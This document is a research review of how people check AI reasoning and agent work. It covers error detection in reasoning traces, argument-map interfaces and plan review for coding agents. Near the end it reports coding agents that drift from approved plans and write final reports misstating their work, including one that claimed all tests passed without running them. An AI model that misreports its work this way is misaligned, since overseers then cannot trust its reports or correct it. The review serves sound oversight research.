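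Balanced accuracy was about 68% for medium responses, 55% for long ones and 48% for short ones, which is no better than guessing. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot". The evidence is weak because there were only seven wrong responses, two or three for each length. The mistakes in the medium responses may have been easier to see. The researchers also didn't write shorter and longer versions of the same response, so responses of different lengths answered different questions.

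The low detection rates are more informative than the effect of length. Participants could have caught each error by comparing the conclusion with the analysis directly above it, but they accepted most of the wrong conclusions in the short and long groups. Some noticed the mismatch, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues propose separating the conclusion from the steps on the screen to make these contradictions easier to see, but they haven't tested this.

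### Traces with a hundred steps

The solutions in these two experiments were short, whereas modern reasoning models can write traces with more than 100 steps, trying several approaches and returning to earlier decisions. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users about an example trace that contained errors. Participants found long traces repetitive and poorly organised, and struggled to connect conclusions with their premises when the model had corrected itself. One participant checked whether the plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty.

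Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, which keeps the sentence as its unit but helps the reader choose which sentences to inspect. A language model labels each sentence's role, such as planning or calculating, and identifies the earlier sentences it depends on. The tool checks factual claims through web searches and translates inferences into formal logic for another program to test. It marks suspected errors in red, links them to the later steps they affect, and groups the sentences into sections with short summaries.

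The researchers compared the tool's flags with human labels on the 13 traces described earlier. On average, it found 80.1% of the faulty sentences, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt found 65.8%, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues designed the tool to favour finding errors, reasoning that a missed error may send the user back through the whole trace while a false flag requires one extra check. But a user may have to make many of these checks. On one trace with 154 checkable sentences, the tool found every error, but only about one flag in 20 was correct. Of its false flags, 44% arose because it had misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it.

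Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two traces. On average, they rated it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate faulty steps and 6.00 for helping them judge correctness. The study had no control group and did not report how many errors participants found, so these ratings are evidence that participants were satisfied with the tool, but not that they found errors accurately.

The sessions show how such a tool can shorten a search. A mathematics student working on a 97-step trace followed the red links back from the final answer to a subtraction where the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but did not reduce that digit. Another participant said that finding the root cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and others found the links hard to follow when there were many of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that treating every simple operation as a separate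 step adds clutter but no meaning, and they plan to combine such operations in a later version.

### The cost of many small units

Checking every sentence can help people find errors. KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes an interface that prompts users to check a conversational search system's answers line by line, without telling them which lines are wrong. In a study of 16 people, the prompts helped participants filter out false claims, but the task took more time and mental effort. The study did not test reasoning traces.

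The effort of checking reasoning grows quickly with its length. Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues took about a minute to judge four to seven steps of school arithmetic, or roughly 11 seconds per step. At that pace, it would take about 26 minutes to judge a trace of 144 sentences, a length taken from research on which sentences influence a model's answer.

False alarms also accumulate. Suppose a reader wrongly flags 1% of sound sentences, and that each judgment is independent of the others. The chance of getting through a sound trace of *n* sentences without a false alarm is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

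chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A reader who is right about 99% of sound sentences would wrongly flag about 76% of sound traces that are 144 sentences long. To keep that figure down to 5%, the reader could wrongly flag only about one sound sentence in 2,800.

The same accumulation makes detection look better than it is. Suppose each flawed trace contains one faulty sentence, and the reader notices it 80% of the time. When the reader misses it, they may still flag the trace because of a false alarm elsewhere, which counts as detecting the flaw.

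| Sentences in the trace | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 5% | 88% |
| 30 | 85% | 26% | 80% |
| 144 | 95% | 76% | 59% |

The reader judges sentences equally well in every row. On the longest traces, the detection rate rises to 95%, but overall performance falls close to chance. A study that reported only the detection rate would make the longest traces look easiest to check.

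Real judgments are not independent. A reader who misunderstands one sentence may wrongly flag several that depend on it, so false alarms can cluster in a few traces. At the same average error rate per sentence, this clustering would bring the share of sound traces with a false alarm below 76%. Readers may also withdraw a flag when a later sentence clears up their doubt. However, an error rate of 1% is optimistic for difficult material, because experts often disagree about steps.

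Larger units give the reader fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If a designer grouped the 144 sentences into 20 steps, the reader could wrongly flag 7% of sound steps and still raise no more false alarms per trace than before. Some formats group the work this way, under a plan or into subproblems. But each larger step contains about seven sentences, so the reader has more text to check before accepting a step and to search for the error after flagging one.

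## Do argument maps make reasoning easier to check?

An argument map puts claims in boxes and draws lines between them to show which claims support or oppose others. A reader can then see which claims each conclusion depends on, whereas a list of steps shows only the order in which a model wrote them.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) traces argument maps back to nineteenth-century logic teaching. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published an influential account of the parts of everyday arguments. Thirty years later a program called gIBIS let groups record issues, positions and arguments as a network, and programs such as Belvedere and Reason!Able then brought maps into classrooms. Until recently, a person had to draw the map, but language models can now do it, so an overseer can receive a map along with an answer.

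### From a paragraph to a map

Suppose a model advises a city to build protected bike lanes because there are fewer injuries to cyclists on streets that have them. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain the six roles that Toulmin distinguished.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what is at issue | The city should add protected bike lanes |
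| Grounds | Give evidence for the claim | Streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries |
| Warrant | Makes the evidence relevant | Safer infrastructure reduces cyclists' risk of a crash |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Transport safety studies and design guidelines |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Especially on busy urban corridors |
| Rebuttal | Says when the claim may fail | Not where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access |

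Writers often leave out the warrant, the assumption that links the evidence to the claim. A reader might accept the injury figures but doubt that the lanes explain them, since the city may have built lanes mainly on quiet streets. In prose, the doubtful assumption may never be stated. A map can give it its own box, so the reader can accept or reject it separately from the evidence.

Cullen and colleagues taught their students a simpler notation. Claims that support a conclusion only in combination, called co-premises, share one green bracket labelled "because". Reasons that support it independently have separate brackets. Objections sit under a red bracket labelled "however", and a dashed border marks an unstated premise.

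In the bike-lane argument, the grounds and the warrant are co-premises, because the injury figures give no reason to build lanes if lanes don't make cycling safer. If the model added that the lanes would also reduce crowding on buses, that would be an independent reason. The distinction shows how much of the argument an error affects, because refuting a co-premise removes the whole reason it belongs to but leaves any independent reasons intact.

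The same notation exposes the mistake in the problem about Janet's ducks. The map of the model's reasoning leads from "16 laid" and "3 eaten", which are both true, to "48 eggs". This inference depends on an unstated premise, shown in a dashed box, such as "the number of eggs is the number laid times the number eaten". The premise is obviously false once somebody writes it out.

This detail makes the map take longer to check. Janet's map has four facts from the problem and four inferences, so the reader has eight items to judge instead of four equations. A model that has misread the problem may also fill the dashed box with something vague and plausible, such as "multiplication gives the total". The map has a place for the missing premise, but how well the reader can check the reasoning depends on what the model writes there.

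### What students gain from building maps

Most of the evidence for argument maps comes from teaching. Cullen and colleagues ran a 12-week seminar at Princeton University seven times between 2013 and 2017, with 15 first-year students each time. Every week, students mapped excerpts from philosophy papers in small groups, typically for three hours. They then spent another five and a half hours on mapping exercises and received individual feedback. This came to about 100 hours over the whole course.

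The 105 seminar students and a control group of 56 other Princeton first-years took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end, while the control group answered 0.5 more. The difference between these gains was 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Seminar students had started with slightly lower scores. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the seminar students' advantage at 1.5 questions.

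Cullen and colleagues also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 by students in an introductory philosophy course who had the same readings and topics. The grader didn't know who had written which essay. The seminar essays scored higher for structure, accuracy and understanding (d = 0.87), but the small sample makes the size of the difference uncertain (confidence interval 0.26 to 1.48).

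The researchers could not randomly assign students to the groups. They recruited the control group mainly from people who had wanted to join the seminar but found it full, which makes the groups more alike but doesn't guarantee they were equally able or motivated. More seriously, the control students had no comparable training in analysing arguments without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the maps and how much from weekly practice, close reading and feedback.

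Reviews of several studies give mixed results. In a meta-analysis, Lin, Chang and colleagues statistically combined the results of 14 studies of argument visualization in higher education. According to a summary by FDU (2026), the university of one of the researchers, the tools improved critical thinking and academic writing, especially among multilingual students and those learning English as a foreign language. Students gained most when the tools came with focused, guided instruction rather than being used throughout a course. If that holds more widely, an overseer might not need 100 hours of training. But the summary gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the gains were large enough to matter in practice.

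An earlier meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer (2014) covered computer programs that support group learning. According to Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023), a service that summarises education research, these programs improved argumentation skills overall (d = 0.39). The two studies that tested argument maps found a smaller effect (d = 0.17), which could be due to chance. Two studies are too few to show that maps don't work, but they show that good results in one setting may not carry over to another.

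Some of this research measures memory and comprehension, which an overseer needs only indirectly. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) examined how mapping affects both in students, and *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that maps improve comprehension. People have to understand an argument before they can check it, but they may understand it and still miss an error.

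A student who builds a map has to decide what each sentence contributes and whether anything is missing, and those decisions are a large part of checking the argument. An overseer who receives a finished map from a model hasn't made those decisions. Cullen and colleagues described plans for laboratory experiments in which untrained people would identify the structure of short texts with the help of either diagrams or matching prose. That is closer to an overseer's situation, although those participants too would receive some instruction first.

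### An experiment with ready-made maps

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared ready-made maps with text in an experiment with 204 people. They first showed an early version to ten researchers and students, who complained that boxes full of sentences felt like reading the text again and that large maps were exhausting to navigate. One suggested a limit of three to four layers, with three to five boxes in each.

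The final version therefore reduces each claim to a few words and shows the full sentence when the reader hovers over it. Colours and line styles distinguish support from objection, and readers can collapse or expand branches.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a question and an answer, which could be right or wrong, and had it construct a map that argued for the answer. The model then turned the map into text, with headings for the main conclusions and bullet points for the premises. Both versions contained the same reasoning, so the experiment tests the effect of presentation. The text was better organised than most reasoning traces, which makes it a demanding comparison for the maps. But the model wrote every map to defend an answer it had been given, so the results don't show whether maps reveal how a model reaches its own answers.

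Participants were adults in the United States, and each saw one format and one kind of problem. In the verbal problems, they had to work out when someone could have visited a place, deduce the order of seven objects, or track seven objects as people swapped them. In the visual problems, they saw a grid of figures with one missing and had to identify the figure that completed the pattern.

Each person answered 15 problems, five easy and ten hard. For each problem, they gave their own answer, read the model's rationale, and then made a final decision. The rationale argued for a wrong answer on one of the easy problems and four of the hard ones.

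The table shows the difference between the graph and text groups in percentage points. A positive number means the behaviour was more common with the graph.

| | Verbal problems | Hard verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | −14.4 | −19.9 | about +11 |
| Gave the right answer when the model was wrong | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right answer | about +3 | about +4 | +18.6 |
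| Accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones | about +3 | +5.7 | −16.5 |

The approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients and the number of questions of each kind. Wang and colleagues don't report any of them as statistically significant, and the 5.7-point improvement on hard verbal problems falls just short of the usual threshold. The other differences are significant.

The graph substantially reduced overreliance on hard verbal problems. People accepted wrong answers less often (by 19.9 points) and gave right answers more often by almost as much (18.2 points). This suggests that the graph did more than make people suspicious, because suspicion alone would have led many of them to replace one wrong answer with another. Some may have worked out the right answer from the graph, while others may have kept a right initial answer that they would have abandoned after reading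 the text.

The graph may still have made people somewhat more suspicious, since those who had it rejected about 4 percentage points more of the right answers to hard verbal problems. If both differences are real, the graph leads to more good decisions when the model is wrong on more than about one hard problem in six. With a more accurate model, the extra right answers people reject would outnumber the extra wrong ones they catch.

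The small number of problems limits how far these results extend. Each participant saw four flawed rationales for hard problems but only one for an easy problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether graphs help with easy problems. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between problems, and another set of flawed rationales might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

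The benefit on verbal problems also seems to depend on the reader. Wang and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The graph cut acceptance of wrong answers by 19.5 points among those who scored high, but made no reliable difference among those who scored low. The researchers treat this split as descriptive, but a related analysis of the whole sample also found that the graph reduced acceptance of wrong answers more among people with a higher need for cognition, and increased their rejection of right answers more.

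### People preferred the less useful format

On verbal problems, people who saw the graph rated their satisfaction 0.76 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who saw the text. They also found the graph less usable, felt they had learned less and reported more mental effort. On visual problems, the graph made decisions worse but raised satisfaction by 0.74 points, engagement by 0.99 and perceived helpfulness by 0.68. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the format that led to worse decisions for both kinds of problem.

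Participants' comments suggest one reason for the low ratings on verbal problems. The graph made the model's mistakes visible, and some people held those mistakes against the graph. One wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." Almost 23% of those who used graphs for verbal problems based their confidence in the design on how accurate the model's reasoning was, compared with 6% of those who used them for visual problems. Others (17.5%) complained about the number of branches.

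### Why did the graph help with only one kind of problem?

Wang and colleagues argue that a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. In a verbal deduction, claims follow from other claims, so each arrow in the graph represents an inference the reader needs to check. A visual pattern depends on the shape, size, shade and position of figures. The graph turned these into statements, which readers had to compare with the picture while also following the arrows. Many participants, including 27% of those who had seen text, asked for highlights or labels on the picture itself.

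The researchers also suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding on visual problems, so they checked less. People with the graph spent 28.2 seconds on each visual problem, versus 36.7 seconds for people with text, even though they rated the task as more demanding. The format made no difference to the time spent on verbal problems.

It seems more likely that many people couldn't use the graph to check the answer, and fell back on their own judgment, than that it gave them a false sense of understanding. A false sense of understanding should make people accept more of the model's answers, but they rejected right answers 18.6 points more often. They may also have accepted more wrong answers to visual problems, although that increase could be due to chance. Being unable to use the graph fits the idea of a mismatch between diagram and problem, and could also explain why people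 spent less time.

Different kinds of error in the two sets of problems may also explain part of the difference. Before the experiment, two coders examined 180 maps, 60 of which argued for wrong answers. Half of those 60 contained a wrong inference from valid evidence, mostly on verbal problems. Another 43% contained false or invented content, especially on visual problems. Wang and colleagues chose the flawed rationales for the experiment to reflect this pattern.

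A map draws attention to inferences, so it should help readers catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, but they have to look at the figure to catch a false description of it. The graph might therefore have helped on visual problems if the errors there had been in the inferences, and helped less on verbal problems if the model had misstated the facts. But differences in error type can't explain why people rejected more right answers to visual problems, because the coders found almost none of these errors in the maps for right answers. An experiment that planted both kinds of error in both kinds of problem could separate the effect of error type from that of problem type.

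The experiment also does not show which features of the graph produced the benefit. The graph shortened the claims and let readers hide branches, while the text showed everything in full. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, a graph of arithmetic steps also did better than plain text, but it did not differ reliably from text shown one step at a time. Part of a map's advantage could therefore come from showing less at once.

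### Adding numbers to a map

Some maps also show how strong each claim is. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, every claim has a base score between 0 and 1 for how credible it is on its own. Supporting arguments then raise the score and attacking arguments lower it.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) used this framework to build what they call argumentative language models. As Nowak and colleagues describe the method, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) then calculates the claim's final strength. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims that are either true or false.

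DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of all the supporters into a single number:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

It combines the attackers into a number A in the same way, and uses 0 for either side if there are no arguments on it. If *b* is the base score of the claim, its final strength is then:

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(S − A), if S is at least as large as A
- *b* − *b*(A − S), if A is larger than S

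For example, suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.3. The supporter is stronger by 0.3, so the claim moves 30% of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.65. Adding a second supporter at 0.5 would raise the combined support, S, to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the claim to 0.75. With only the original supporter and an attacker at 0.9, the claim would instead move 30% of the way from 0.5 to 0, which gives 0.35. When the arguments have supporters and attackers of their own, the calculation starts with the outermost ones and works inwards.

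An overseer can see what causes each change in a claim's score. Someone who thinks the attacking argument deserves 0.6 instead of 0.3 can change that number and watch the claim's score return to 0.5. Researchers call this contestability. ArgLLM-App, a later program by Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), lets users change scores or add their own arguments.

The final score can still be misleading because DF-QuAD treats every supporter as an independent reason, so it cannot represent premises that support a claim only when combined. Suppose a map of Janet's problem gave "16 laid" and "3 eaten" a strength of 1, because both are true, and linked them as supporters to "48 eggs". That false claim would also get a strength of 1. The score would reflect the error only if the map also contained an argument against multiplying.

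Repetition has a similar effect, because two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.6 combine to 0.84 even if they give the same evidence in different words. If the supporting arguments have a combined strength of 0.9 and the attacking arguments do too, the claim keeps its base score, as it would with no arguments. A reader who looks only at the score therefore cannot tell whether a claim is strongly disputed or unexamined.

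The scores that go into the calculation also come from the language model. A reader can check that the rule turns 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.65, but not whether 0.6 was a reasonable score. An experiment with medical questions tested whether people benefit from seeing uncertainty scores on a map.

### Changing the map and asking again

Nowak and colleagues built Glassbox, a chat program that adds an argument map to each answer. Glassbox can base the map on Toulmin's roles, a quantitative framework, probabilities or formal rules of inference, and it can choose among these itself. Before a map appears, other language models can judge whether it is valid, readable and complete. If at least half of them reject it, the original model tries to repair it. Users can see the verdicts. If the map has numbers, they can also change, add or remove arguments.

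In Nowak and colleagues' demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request in one month. Two of three judges reject the first map because its two supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim. In the repaired map, the claim that the researcher should accept scores 40%. The researcher thinks the model has underestimated how much time is available and raises the score of the argument about time from 0.60 to 0.90, which lifts the claim to 52%. After the researcher submits the change with a note, the model drops an argument about other commitments, and the claim rises to 63%.

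The two increases have different causes. The program used the changed score to calculate the rise from 40% to 52%, so the researcher could see exactly where it came from. The rise to 63% came after the model reconsidered its arguments in response to the researcher's view. The new argument map may be more accurate, but the model may also have gone along with what the researcher wanted. The instructions allow the model to defend its original map, but the demonstration doesn't show how readily it does so when a user is wrong.

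Nowak and colleagues tested whether producing maps makes answers less accurate. With the judges switched off, they compared four kinds of map with ordinary chain of thought, using two models and three sets of questions. Accuracy was higher with a map in 10 of these 24 comparisons, lower in 12 and the same in 2. The largest gain was 3.0 percentage points, for maps with probabilities on difficult academic questions. The largest loss was 5.1 points, for the quantitative framework on questions that require several unstated steps. Maps did not consistently lower accuracy, but a designer would have to check accuracy for the chosen combination of model, map and task.

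These tests measured the models' answers, not how well people can judge them. Nowak and colleagues say they have not yet compared the judges' verdicts with people's or tested whether the maps are faithful. They also plan to study whether maps help people find planted errors. Until someone does, a judge's approval should not reassure an overseer much, especially because Glassbox still displays a map even if it fails after every attempted repair.

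### Finding the assumption that no document states

Glassbox maps a model's answer, whereas GroundWork, built by Vink and colleagues, maps the arguments in a collection of documents. GroundWork extracts claims, grounds, warrants and the other roles, and links them to their source passages. Users assemble their own argument from these parts. The language model can suggest additions, which the user must accept before they enter the argument.

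Vink and colleagues illustrate GroundWork with a cancer drug that did well in mice and then failed in a clinical trial. An imagined researcher enters the claim that adding the drug to an existing treatment improves outcomes. GroundWork finds 16 items in support and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the trial, 27.7% of patients who received the combination responded, compared with 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone.

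The supporting case depends on the warrant that good results in mice predict benefits for patients. None of the six papers states this warrant, so a reader who checked every sentence against its source would find nothing wrong. GroundWork adds the warrant to the map and marks it as inferred. The researcher can then question it and replace the original claim with a narrower one about mice.

This example is the strongest case for mapping, because the faulty part of the argument is missing from the text. It also shows the danger of counting supporting findings, since 12 findings that share one doubtful assumption are not 12 independent reasons. However, Vink and colleagues wrote the scenario themselves to demonstrate the system, so it doesn't show how often a model would identify the crucial warrant or how often a user would notice it among the other boxes.

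Four professionals gave feedback on GroundWork: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. In sessions of about an hour, the researchers guided each of them through the system with example documents and asked how it related to their work. The researchers did not compare the participants' performance with and without the map. The executive liked being able to judge the parts of an argument separately, and the immunologist said that every paper in the field had parts that fitted Toulmin's roles.

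The participants also described judgments that the map left out. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of rulings from lower courts, and the immunologist gave little weight to papers that were not yet peer-reviewed. Two boxes can have the same role in an argument but deserve very different weight. Vink and colleagues conclude that a system should show the source, date and status of each piece of evidence but leave the weighing to the expert.

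The data analyst was unsure about receiving a finished map at all. For the analyst, working through documents and connecting the pieces was "also my way of learning to understand those documents", and handing that work to a model would mean giving up some control. The Princeton students learned by doing this same work. Vink and colleagues suggest that a system could present part of a structure and let the user complete it. The user would then help decide how the claims fit together, but this would take longer than reading a finished map.

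## Can people judge reasoning from a plan or a summary?

A plan describes how a model intends to do a task, and a summary describes what it did. Both are much shorter than the raw trace, so an overseer has time to read one in full. But a description of the work can be sensible even when the work is faulty.

In the duck problem, the plan shows the mistake, but a summary might hide it. Someone could summarize the model's four equations as "worked out how many eggs were left after breakfast and baking, then multiplied by the price", which describes the right method.

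| | What it leaves out | Mistakes a reader could catch | Mistakes a reader would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Everything that happens once the work starts | A wrong goal, a missing stage, an unwise action | Slips in execution, departures from the plan |
| Summary | Abandoned attempts and most intermediate results | A wrong goal, an unwise action already taken | Slips in the omitted steps, work described but never done |
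| Raw trace | Any computation the model didn't write out | All of these, if the model wrote them down | Errors buried in a long text |

Only the plan lets an overseer stop a harmful action before it happens, so designers often use the plan as the unit for approval.

### Editing an agent's plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people benefit from reviewing plans. Each of the 248 participants supervised an agent, a model that acts through software tools, on six everyday tasks. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and acted only in a simulation.

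Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Independently of this, some approved or corrected each action, while for others the agent carried out the plan automatically. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

The table compares the group that could change nothing with the group that could both edit the plan and correct the actions. The trust figures come from the first group, whose members all judged the same plans.

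| Task | Quality of the original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without involvement | Correct result with both kinds of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

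On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones. If distrusting a plan counts as flagging it as flawed, their balanced accuracy was about 51%, hardly better than guessing. This standard is strict, because He and colleagues called a plan good only if it covered every requirement and gave every necessary detail. The flawed plan for the credit card payment usually worked anyway, but 89% of people also trusted the currency plan, which never worked.

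That plan put two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, into a single step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but the plan looks correct to anyone who isn't thinking about how the software will carry it out.

The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. Its plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and nobody could have found that mistake by reading the plan. Letting people correct the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, even when they couldn't edit the plan.

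Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan on average, but made the TV repair plan and all three good plans worse. Across the six tasks, the four groups got correct results between 47% and 56% of the time, with no reliable difference between them. Involvement also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence.

He et al. found that of 717 cases in which the final plan had the top quality rating, 235 (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, but people still can't detect them by reading the plan.

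### Approving plans for code

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now have plan modes, in which the agent studies the existing code and proposes changes before it edits anything. Developers also use this stage to decide what they want. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) calls this co-planning and says its purpose is to identify the key requirements, reduce misunderstandings and make later oversight easier.

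Developers don't always read the plans closely. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the code later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

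Even careful readers can miss a plan's flaws. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki, so nothing in the agent's plan or the code it had studied indicated the problem.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make such gaps easier to notice. It has the agent list its assumptions and the evidence for each, explain important decisions, and identify any sources it couldn't reach. Developers can reject an assumption, comment on any passage or add a test that the finished work must pass. Sixteen developers planned two new features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with an ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Sonnet 5 and half used GPT-5.6 Sol.

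| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

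With Waypoint, developers made more requests about substance and fewer about layout. They also became more willing to let the agent proceed, although their scores on a short comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly. The researchers planted no errors, so the study doesn't show whether this extra willingness was justified. Lim and colleagues' six-format experiment tests plans with planted errors, but on short reasoning problems.

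After the sessions, agents carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. Every result passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 results produced without a plan. The tests therefore couldn't show a benefit from reviewing plans. They also missed serious omissions. One agent passed every test even though it finished only the server code and skipped the web and mobile changes in its plan.

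The last row of the table is more informative because it tracks individual requests from the plan to the code. One developer asked for a final check of the result against every requirement, and the accepted plan included this check, but the agent never did it. Waypoint may have done better for reasons other than its review screen, since Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence as it works, and the developers' requests differed between the two conditions.

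An overseer could instead approve each action, which would catch some departures from the plan. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, opening a customer file and sending an email may each be harmless, but emailing the file to a stranger is not, so the person approving the email has to remember that the file was opened.

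An action can also be correct and still need approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book an airport ride but may still want it to check before booking. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched agents depended on risk, trust, time and fatigue. Asking them about every small action would use up attention they need for the risky ones.

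### How far agents depart from their plans

Approving a plan gives an overseer control only if the agent follows it. Felder and colleagues report that some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed the agent would follow the plan, and relied on the plan instead of reviewing the code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' plans with their actions in a public collection of 5,851 sessions, which developers had recorded while using the agents on their own projects. Software had logged every action, so the researchers could check what the agents wrote against a record the agents hadn't written.

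The researchers first selected passages that might contain plans by looking for phrases such as "I'll" and "let me", and treated the agent's last message as its report. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then listed the plan units (each an action the agent said it would take) and the claim units (each a statement about what it had done or achieved). Some agents had also kept a structured task list, and the researchers used its entries directly as plan units. They collected 45,206 plan units and 20,641 claim units, then sorted these and the logged actions into six types, such as reading files, editing them and running commands.

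In 535 sessions, the agent had produced both a task list and a plan in prose. The two agreed very little, with an average F1 score of 0.275. F1 measures the overlap between two lists, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match:

F1 = 2 × items in common / (items in list A + items in list B)

Two seven-item lists that share two items would score 0.29. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain that agents typically write the task list early, from the user's request, but write the prose plan after reading some code and cover only the next few steps in it. An overseer who approves one has therefore approved little of what the other contains.

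To measure departures, the researchers looked for the longest series of planned steps that also appeared in the log in the same order:

divergence = 1 − steps in that series / steps in the plan

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but only reads and edits, the divergence between its plan and its actions is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Divergence averaged 0.36 over 2,646 sessions, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

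These figures are approximate. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would count as following its plan, because both actions have the same type. Conversely, the researchers checked 171 extracted plan units by hand and found 33 that the agent hadn't stated, so an agent could appear to have abandoned a step it never planned.

An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, such as learning something from the code that makes the plan obsolete. Developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). An overseer shouldn't treat every departure as a fault, but may still need to know about one that affects something they cared about when they approved the plan.

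### What an agent's final report leaves out

Reports were little help in finding departures. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report had four claims, so reports referred to only 9.4% of actions on average. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone had an average F1 score of 0.20. No people took part, and a developer who knew the project might do better than the model.

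A short report can still be useful if it mentions the right things. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as whether a bug was fixed, and the log often contains no action that would confirm them. According to one report, all tests had passed, and a developer reading it would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them.

The study doesn't establish how often reports are wrong. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

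Reports also resembled the plan more closely as the agent's actions departed from it (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log better than the plan when the agent followed its plan exactly, and the plan better than the log when it departed furthest. An overseer who compares the report with the approved plan may therefore find good agreement in exactly the sessions where the agent didn't follow the plan. The measure is coarse because a typical report contains only four claims, and the data don't show why the pattern occurs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the log next to the plan and report, and marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verified.

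### Who can still read the raw reasoning

A log records an agent's actions but not its reasons. An overseer who wants the reasons would need the reasoning trace, which the largest providers withhold.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026). According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting now returns the raw chain of thought. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers receive no reasoning text unless they request a summary, which a different model writes. Several of the newer models may refuse if a developer instead asks them to put their internal reasoning in the answer.

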